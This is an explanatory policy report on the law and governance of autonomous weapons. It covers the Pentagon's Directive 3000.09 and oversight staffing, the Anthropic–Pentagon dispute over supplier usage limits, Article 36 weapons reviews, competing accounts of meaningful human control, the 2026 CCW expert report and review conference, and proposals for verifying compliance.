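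It is unclear whether the final bill includes these provisions. In October the think tank Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include firm safeguards. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December, according to Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and on research and testing have no section headed as a framework for human judgment, though they have sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned vessels and on standards for autonomous defences against drones. Negotiators may have dropped the Senate text, or such provisions may appear in a later title.

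Any rule on testing also depends on the people who carry it out. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees its use of AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the department's chief AI office had problems with staffing and with coordination between offices. GAO recommended that it define roles in its main forum for resolving problems and address its staff shortage. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department that month.

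The audit covers AI in general, so it is not evidence that a senior review of a weapon has failed. But Directive 3000.09 relies on the same AI office to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons, and gives it a seat in the working group. The directive also relies on the director of operational test and evaluation. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

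The Pentagon plans to field many more unmanned systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets the timetable (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation.

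The new command would have some of the powers of a military service and might buy weapons as well as use them. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command must submit weapons for senior review. Other combatant commands only have to use weapons as approved. Unless officials amend that list, it may be unclear who has to submit a weapon that the new command develops.

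### Whether a supplier may set limits

Companies that supply AI to the military have their own policies on its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but did not allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure that restricts the use of its products in defence work. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them.

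Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued mainly that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. A supplier may well know more than its customer about how a model fails. The company could also point out that the Pentagon's own safeguard was a directive that the Pentagon could rewrite.

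The Pentagon argued that authority over the use of force belongs to elected leaders and the officers under them, because they answer for it and a company does not. If each supplier could impose its own rules, commanders would have to check contract terms as well as the law, and a supplier that objected to an operation might withdraw a tool partway through. Officials also said that law and policy already restrained the uses that worried Anthropic.

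That last reply is less convincing for weapons, because no US law prohibits fully autonomous weapons in general and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review. A contract for all lawful uses would therefore include them. But a supplier's limit gives the public little lasting protection, because it binds one product and the government can buy another. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within a day or so of the break with Anthropic. A supplier's limit would also not affect a weapon like the Harpy, which does not need a language model.

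Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its models.

Government policy has since become more general. GAO notes that the department's AI strategy of January 2026 had already called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of, disable or secretly change an AI system that forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. NSPM-11 does not clearly distinguish remote shut-offs from agreed restrictions,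 although a ban on shut-offs is easier to defend because a buyer who accepts a restriction knows about it before relying on the product.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state that buys a loitering munition therefore cannot rely solely on the manufacturer's assurances.

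More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but only a small minority have publicly described a standing procedure for reviewing new weapons. They include Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed new weapons since the 1970s, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Of the five countries that reportedly use the Harpy, China and South Korea are parties, while India, Israel and Turkey are not. Article 36 does not specify how states should conduct a review or require them to publish the result.

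For many weapons, the main legal question is whether a treaty bans them or whether they are indiscriminate by design. The lawfulness of a weapon that searches for emissions depends largely on where it flies, so a useful review would attach conditions, such as permitted types of radar and terrain, a maximum flight time and the information a commander needs before launch. Reviewers need test data to set those conditions, so lawyers have to work with engineers from early in development.

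A review examines a weapon at one moment, so it can miss later changes in the weapon's behaviour. A system that continued learning in the field could develop a target profile that no reviewer saw. Most systems do not learn in the field, but engineers update their software and analysts add new signals to their libraries. In the earlier invented example of an area with 200 emitters, the system wrongly matched 2 percent of the non-military ones, and 29 percent of its matches were wrong. If an update broadened the library and raised the 2 percent to 4, the wrong matches would increase from 3.8 to 7.6 and make up 44 percent of all matches, even though the aircraft and its warhead had not changed.

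Repeating the whole review after every update would be slow, but a force with an outdated radar library might attack the wrong radars. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. It also requires testers to check that updates have not weakened critical safety features. People could disagree about whether adding one radar to the library is a substantial difference. A firmer rule would depend on test results, for example by requiring a new review whenever an update produces more false matches on a standard set of recorded civilian signals. This test would not cover civilian devices missing from the recordings, so someone would have to keep the set up to date.

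### Other countries' policies

The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic lists the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Israel among the states investing in autonomous weapons. None of the four has published a review procedure as detailed as the American one.

The British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy says the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean approving each strike or setting limits before launch. In 2024 the ministry added rules on testing and accountability for military AI, and its lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews.

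In a 2022 paper, China distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has all five of these features: it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, has indiscriminate effects, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon would have all five. An acceptable weapon stays under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. The Harpy, which China has bought, fits neither description if it flies without a communications link, because nobody can suspend it and it does not learn.

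Russia's defence ministry published principles for AI weapons in 2022. Russia accepts that people should keep control of these weapons, but holds that each state may decide how, and counts limits on targets, time and area as possible methods. This policy could allow the V2U drone as long as somebody restricted where it flew, even if Ukrainian investigators are right that it chooses its own targets.

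Israel has published less than the other three about how it approves autonomous weapons. Its officials have said that existing law is sufficient, that human judgment remains part of the process, and that military lawyers review new weapons. Israel has not published a review of the Harpy, so a foreign buyer that needs to know how often the weapon mistakes one radar for another has to get the data from the manufacturer or run its own trials.

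## The dispute over an international requirement of human control

No treaty states how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons, so each government follows its own policy. Most parties to the CCW want to negotiate a common rule. The United States and Russia have resisted, and because the parties decide by consensus, either country can block it. Supporters of a rule make ethical arguments about machines that kill people, and not all of these apply to a weapon that attacks radars or antennas.

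### Responsibility for a machine's choice

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make such choices, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict what it will do. The commander sent it out but did not order this attack. Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons if no one is responsible for the deaths they cause. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to bear full responsibility.

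The United States rejected this line of thought in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on autonomous weapons. It argued that "machines are not intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for their decisions when they use weapons with autonomous functions. On this view, a commander who releases a weapon knowing that it might select the wrong target risks other people's lives, and deserves blame if the risk was unreasonable. The argument deals well with carelessness but less well with cases in which everyone was careful and the weapon still killed the wrong people, although ordinary weapons also cause accidents for which nobody is to blame.

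Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than a Harpy, which compares signals with a library and does nothing resembling making a choice of its own. If a Harpy destroys an airport radar, investigators can ask who put that signal in the library, who chose the area, and whether the commander knew about the airport. The problem with emission-homing weapons is more practical, because an analyst, a manufacturer and a commander may each have contributed a small part of the error, and a court may find that none of them was reckless enough to be convicted.

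### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a different argument in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that a human should decide whether to use lethal force and so take on the moral weight of each death, which a machine cannot do because it has no morality and no life to lose. In later articles he developed this into an argument about dignity, in which a person selected by a machine is treated as a set of data and has nobody to appeal to for mercy. By this reasoning, a machine would wrong the people it killed even if it never misidentified anyone.

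Critics such as the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubt that this distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons. A gunner who shells a grid square does not consider each person in it, and those people have no chance to appeal to the gunner either. Someone about to be killed may also care much more about surviving than about who or what made the decision. If machines killed fewer civilians than people did, requiring people to decide would result in more civilian deaths. Heyns himself accepted that autonomous weapons might save lives in some circumstances, and he asked for national moratoria, rather than an immediate permanent ban, while states worked out a policy.

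The argument from dignity is weakest against a weapon aimed at equipment. A munition that strikes an unattended antenna has not selected a person to kill. If it also kills a farmer nearby, that death is a side effect, as it would be with a shell. A crewed radar van is a harder case because the weapon selects a target that the commander knows will have people inside. The commander has at least decided that a crew may die, though not which crew.

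### Whether machines might obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might one day comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10 percent admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property without need. A robot feels no anger or fear, and because it does not have to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it has better evidence. Arkin also thought a robot would be less likely than a soldier to interpret new information to fit existing expectations, an error he saw in the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner. He proposed an "ethical governor", software between the targeting system and the weapon that would block any attack violating its coded rules.

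Such software can enforce a rule only if it can detect the facts that the rule depends on. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that no sensor can reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, because the distinction often depends on what a person intends. A fair version of Arkin's comparison would also be between a robot and a soldier with the same sensors, because an army can give soldiers any sensors that are better than their eyes. A government that orders a massacre would find an obedient machine more useful than troops who might refuse, unless somebody it could not overrule had written the coded rules.

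Arkin did not claim that existing machines met his standard, and he later supported a moratorium until they did. His argument is more plausible for radars than for people, because software can recognise some military radars by their signals, and an unmanned aircraft can wait without risking a pilot. But anger and revenge explain few mistaken attacks on emitters. The American pilot who hit a friendly Patriot radar in 2003 apparently lacked information, and a robot with the same receiver would have lacked it too.

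These three arguments therefore support human control less strongly for attacks on equipment than for attacks on people. The case for control over attacks on equipment rests mostly on the legal and practical need for somebody to know how a device is used and what is around it, because the signal does not reveal either.

### Accounts of meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It started from the observations that few people would accept a machine applying force with no human control at all, and that a person who merely presses a button when a computer gives a signal does not have control in any substantial sense. In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), the group listed what control would need: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the weapon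 and its surroundings; timely human judgment with the possibility of intervening; and a system that holds people to account.

Article 36 wants people to exercise this control over each attack. It worried that armed forces might stretch the word "attack" to cover everything a weapon does over a wide area and a long period. A commander could then make one legal judgment for an operation that had previously required dozens. If the Harpy's nine-hour search over a whole region counts as one attack, for example, no one has to make any judgment after launch.

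The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapted from a theory of free will and moral responsibility. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its environment that bear on those reasons. Their "tracing" condition requires that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

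Neither condition requires an operator at the controls. An approver with 20 seconds and a map marker may fail both. A munition with no communications link might satisfy both in a stretch of desert where the only matching emitters are enemy radars, because its one sensor responds to nearly everything relevant to the decision to strike. The same munition would fail the tracking condition over a village, because a family's return to the farm is a reason not to strike but would not change the weapon's behavior. The account explains well why surroundings matter as much as the weapon, but it would be hard to apply as a legal rule because a court would first have to settle which moral reasons were relevant.

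Unlike both accounts, the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves the level open and avoids the word "control". American officials have argued that control over a machine is only a means of ensuring that the weapon carries out the commander's intentions. A homing missile that nobody can steer may do that more accurately than an unguided bomb. The argument has merit, but it assumes that the commander's intentions were specific enough to protect the people near the target.

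In the CCW talks, the Dutch chair of the expert group tried to combine the two vocabularies in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states wanted a binding requirement of this kind to apply throughout a weapon's life. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected that the law of war contains no such requirement, that states understand the terms differently, and that combining them would only create more room for disagreement. It preferred to spell out the existing rules and the practical measures that help people follow them.

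The final report of September 2026 instead uses "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Dropping "context-appropriate" has a limited effect because neither phrase specifies when a person must decide or what that person must know. The practical requirements therefore depend mostly on the accompanying measures.

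The table applies each standard to a munition that searches for one type of radio relay and that nobody can contact after launch. The results are inferences, and supporters of each standard might dispute them.

| Standard | A small valley that staff have just studied | A region that nobody has studied |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Doubtful, because nobody can intervene | Fails |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if the signal and the area together settle whether a strike is right | Fails |
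| US standard | Can pass after senior review | The directive sets no fixed limit, but the commander must still obey the law of war |
| December 2025 draft of the rolling text | Can pass | Probably fails, because nobody can anticipate the effects |

### The rolling text

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contains rules of three strengths. Some uses are "prohibited", human judgement and control are "needed", and states "should" take many practical measures.

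The draft would prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It would also prohibit attacks on civilians, and the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances. States could not make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. These rules stay close to existing law. The draft does not include the ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people.

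The measures would more directly affect an attack like the one on the brigade's communications. A commander might, for example, send a munition with no link to an operator to search the valley until dark for the type of radio relay the brigade uses.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets | The commander must do this for every possible relay site before launch |
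| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | The order sets all four, but the draft gives no maximum for any of them |
| The weapon may not significantly change its own mission parameters | Met if the signal library stays the same during the flight |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation | A timer is enough, so the weapon needs no link |
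| Operation within a defined perimeter and against military objects only | The valley is a perimeter, but the commander must know that no civilian relay there would match |
| Testing, training, and steps against bias and automation bias | Mostly met or missed long before this attack |

The draft accepts advance authorisation in principle, but makes its lawfulness depend on what the commander knows. A careful commander could comply without seeing a picture of the relay that the munition hits. The draft also requires a human assessment and prohibits effects that nobody can anticipate, and a commander who was careless would have difficulty meeting those requirements.

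The draft's measure on automation bias covers planners and people who can veto a strike, but not officers who approve strikes on a computer's recommendation. This is because the draft does not describe a weapon as autonomous if it cannot strike until an operator approves the target.

### The final report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026, after three years of talks. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that it was still uncertain on the last day whether the group would agree on anything.

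Reaching agreement required large cuts to the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. It attributes the weakening to Russia and the United States, among others. The paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons had been removed a day earlier. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might have weakened existing duties.

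Another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers a preparatory meeting the following week. Brazil said the final text no longer recognised the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. France said the text lacked legal reviews of modified systems and any limit on a system changing its own mission parameters. Italy noted that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". France and Spain said the report kept a two-tier structure of prohibitions and regulations, but Cuba regretted that it did not reflect one.

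Brazil's point matters most for weapons that home on emissions. The rule that a Harpy sent over an unstudied region would most clearly break is the one against effects that nobody can anticipate. Cutting that rule does not make such a launch lawful, because Additional Protocol I still forbids indiscriminate attacks. But a state defending the launch will not have to answer a sentence written specifically for autonomous weapons. The chair said the report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, and a critic of the launch could still cite that requirement.

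The report also changed the description of an autonomous weapon to cover weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and of killing someone in the process, without intervention by a human operator. According to SIPRI, China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description. The description still seems to cover an explosive munition sent against an unattended antenna, because the munition only has to be capable of killing someone.

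In a statement before the adoption, recorded in a United Nations transcript, the chair confirmed that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that a weapon's purpose or main function is irrelevant. He also explained that a "specific group of targets", a phrase resembling the one in the US directive, means a group that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they only name a class and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. A system ordered to attack any relay of a certain type in the valley would clearly count as autonomous under this reading.

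These explanations are not fully consistent. A munition that can search for its own targets counts as autonomous if the test is what it can do, even when an officer has sent it to one antenna, but not for that attack if the test is whether the officer chose the target. Exempting only weapons that cannot choose their own targets could reconcile the explanations, but a state that owns a two-mode weapon such as the Mini Harpy will probably prefer the test based on the officer's choice. Colombia wants future work to build on the chair's explanations as well as the report. Turkey regards the description as provisional.

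EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises a further doubt about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which left out equipment that a weapon can do without, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The new phrase is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may detect an emitter, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it, so the combination that counts as the weapon can change from one attack to the next. On a broad reading, a radar or a data-processing centre might need a legal review because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. The chair said the new words meant the same as the old. The broader reading would at least cover targeting software that runs separately from the warhead.

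### Whether existing law is enough

Russia holds that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. It also repeated its policy of letting each state decide the form of human control. Turkey takes a similar view and opposes a binding instrument. It joined the consensus, on the understanding that the report creates no new duties and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

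The United States praised the September report and asked for more time. It wanted experts to work out in detail how existing rules apply, perhaps in subgroups on particular legal or technical issues, and it wanted states to share information voluntarily about their own practice. Outside the CCW, it voted against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025, after supporting a similar one the year before, because it feared a step towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

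India stressed that states face different threats and that rules should not stigmatise a technology or impede legitimate research. It favoured further deliberation in the CCW. China supports developing rules there by consensus. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China's position keeps a verbal commitment to human control but leaves much room for interpretation.

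There is a good case for relying on existing law. The duties to distinguish civilian objects, weigh civilian harm and take precautions do not depend on the technology, so they cover weapons not yet invented. A new treaty could go out of date, or states could read it as allowing whatever it omits. It might also stop a force from using a weapon that would have spared civilians.

The main weakness of this case is that the existing rules specify what an attack must achieve but not how people must prepare it. Two governments can accept the duty to take feasible precautions yet disagree about whether it permits a nine-hour search by a weapon that nobody can recall. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A treaty could settle such questions, for example by requiring a means of recall or limiting searches to areas that staff have recently assessed. The September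 report settles hardly any of them, so it does little to address either side's arguments.

Other states fear agreeing on rules that the main users of these weapons would ignore. Singapore said that many consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but that a premature one, without the states that develop and operate these weapons, would hardly be effective. The Philippines instead stressed that the issue concerns every country and that the great military powers should not dominate the discussion.

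### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the parties met in Geneva. In September 2025, 42 states called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

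In October 2026 seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. A protocol is a binding treaty attached to the convention. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested finishing by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Voting for a resolution does not commit a state to a treaty, so the vote is better evidence of interest than of willingness to be bound.

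The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, in which Russia held up the proceedings (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. By the middle of the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist, though this is a looser criterion than active support for a mandate.

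Løvold, who writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday its main parts were in square brackets, which meant that states had not agreed on them. On Friday a draft referred to a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify existing law. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text no longer provided for a protocol, but it still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word and to the mention, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Both were removed by half past three.

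The final mandate requires the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding, and that the group will make a recommendation once it has a draft. During the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the outcome as a glass "half full or half empty", while activists said governments had postponed the problem for two more years.

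Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" probably changed less than the headlines implied. Even under a full negotiating mandate, Russia or the United States could have blocked the final treaty, because adopting it also requires consensus. The experts can still draft articles that resemble a protocol's. But the majority did lose agreement on the goal of binding rules. A state that dislikes the draft in 2028 can now say it never accepted that goal, without having to explain why it is abandoning it.

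### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could hold their own conference, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, or work through the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote and launched the talks on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Panama also mentioned Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. That would allow talks to start despite objections, but the parties would probably still expect to adopt any protocol by consensus.

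The ban on anti-personnel mines shows what such a treaty can do. In 1996 the parties to the CCW could agree only to limit these mines, so Canada invited willing states to write a ban. More than 160 countries joined, and they destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The open trade in the mines almost ended, even though the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. But the ban did not stop Russia from laying mines across Ukraine, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia.

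A treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members' armed forces, stop their companies from selling prohibited systems, and give allies of the United States a reason to ask what a shared operation involves. Over time it might affect how non-members judge their own weapons. At first it would have little effect on weapons that home in on emissions. Of the five countries that reportedly use the Harpy, Turkey opposes a binding instrument, India, China and South Korea want to continue discussions in the CCW, and Israel has said that existing law is sufficient. Russia, which builds the V2U, would almost certainly stay out as well.

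A separate treaty also has disadvantages. Although South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, it warned against moving the talks out of the CCW because several sets of rules could deepen divisions. If supporters send their diplomats to a new process, the major powers may also find it easier to let the CCW talks fade. But a majority with no alternative has little bargaining power, and the landmine precedent suggests that states will accept a strong text sooner when those who object cannot veto it. A treaty without the main users of these weapons would at first bind mostly states that do not own them, so finishing sooner would help most if the treaty also restricted exports and components.

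### Checking compliance

Autonomy is harder for inspectors to check than the number of missiles a state has or the destruction of its mines, because a software update may allow a munition that once needed an operator's approval to attack without it. Examining the code before use would not ensure compliance, since the owner could change it afterwards. States also guard this software closely, because an enemy who knew which signals a weapon looks for could avoid it. Turkey put on record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

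Wreckage provides some evidence of whether an operator could have controlled a weapon. The drones that investigators examined after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, so nobody could have approved a target in flight. A treaty that banned weapons without a working link to an operator would be easier to check than one that banned certain software. But it would also be cruder, because it would forbid a munition sent to attack one antenna that staff had carefully studied, and permit a weapon with a modem its operator never used.

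In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who work on arms control, proposed that states check records of attack decisions instead of inspecting the machines. Under the plan in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a force would keep a secret record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. It would give an international body only a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anybody alters the file. If another state later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the accused state could produce the record, and inspectors could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had altered it since.

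Inspectors could also examine a random sample of records. If 5 percent of a force's attacks lacked proper approval, a sample of 60 records would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such case. They could therefore expose a false claim that every strike was approved even if they saw only a small part of the force's files.

A hash proves that a file has not changed, but not that it was true when it was created, so a dishonest force could record an approval that no person gave. A force might also leave out some attacks, so inspectors would need an independent list of strikes to compare with the records. Even a genuine record of an operator pressing a key after five seconds would not show that the operator had checked anything before approving the strike.

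Records would work fairly well for advance authorisation. The force could deposit the hash of the commander's order before launch, so that nobody could later widen the area or extend the time limit undetected to cover a stray strike. If the order listed the evidence consulted, it would also show whether the commander had known about a village phone mast or had not looked. This would not require access to the weapon's software, but states would have to keep records that might incriminate their own officers, and the experts removed the word "traceability" from the September report.
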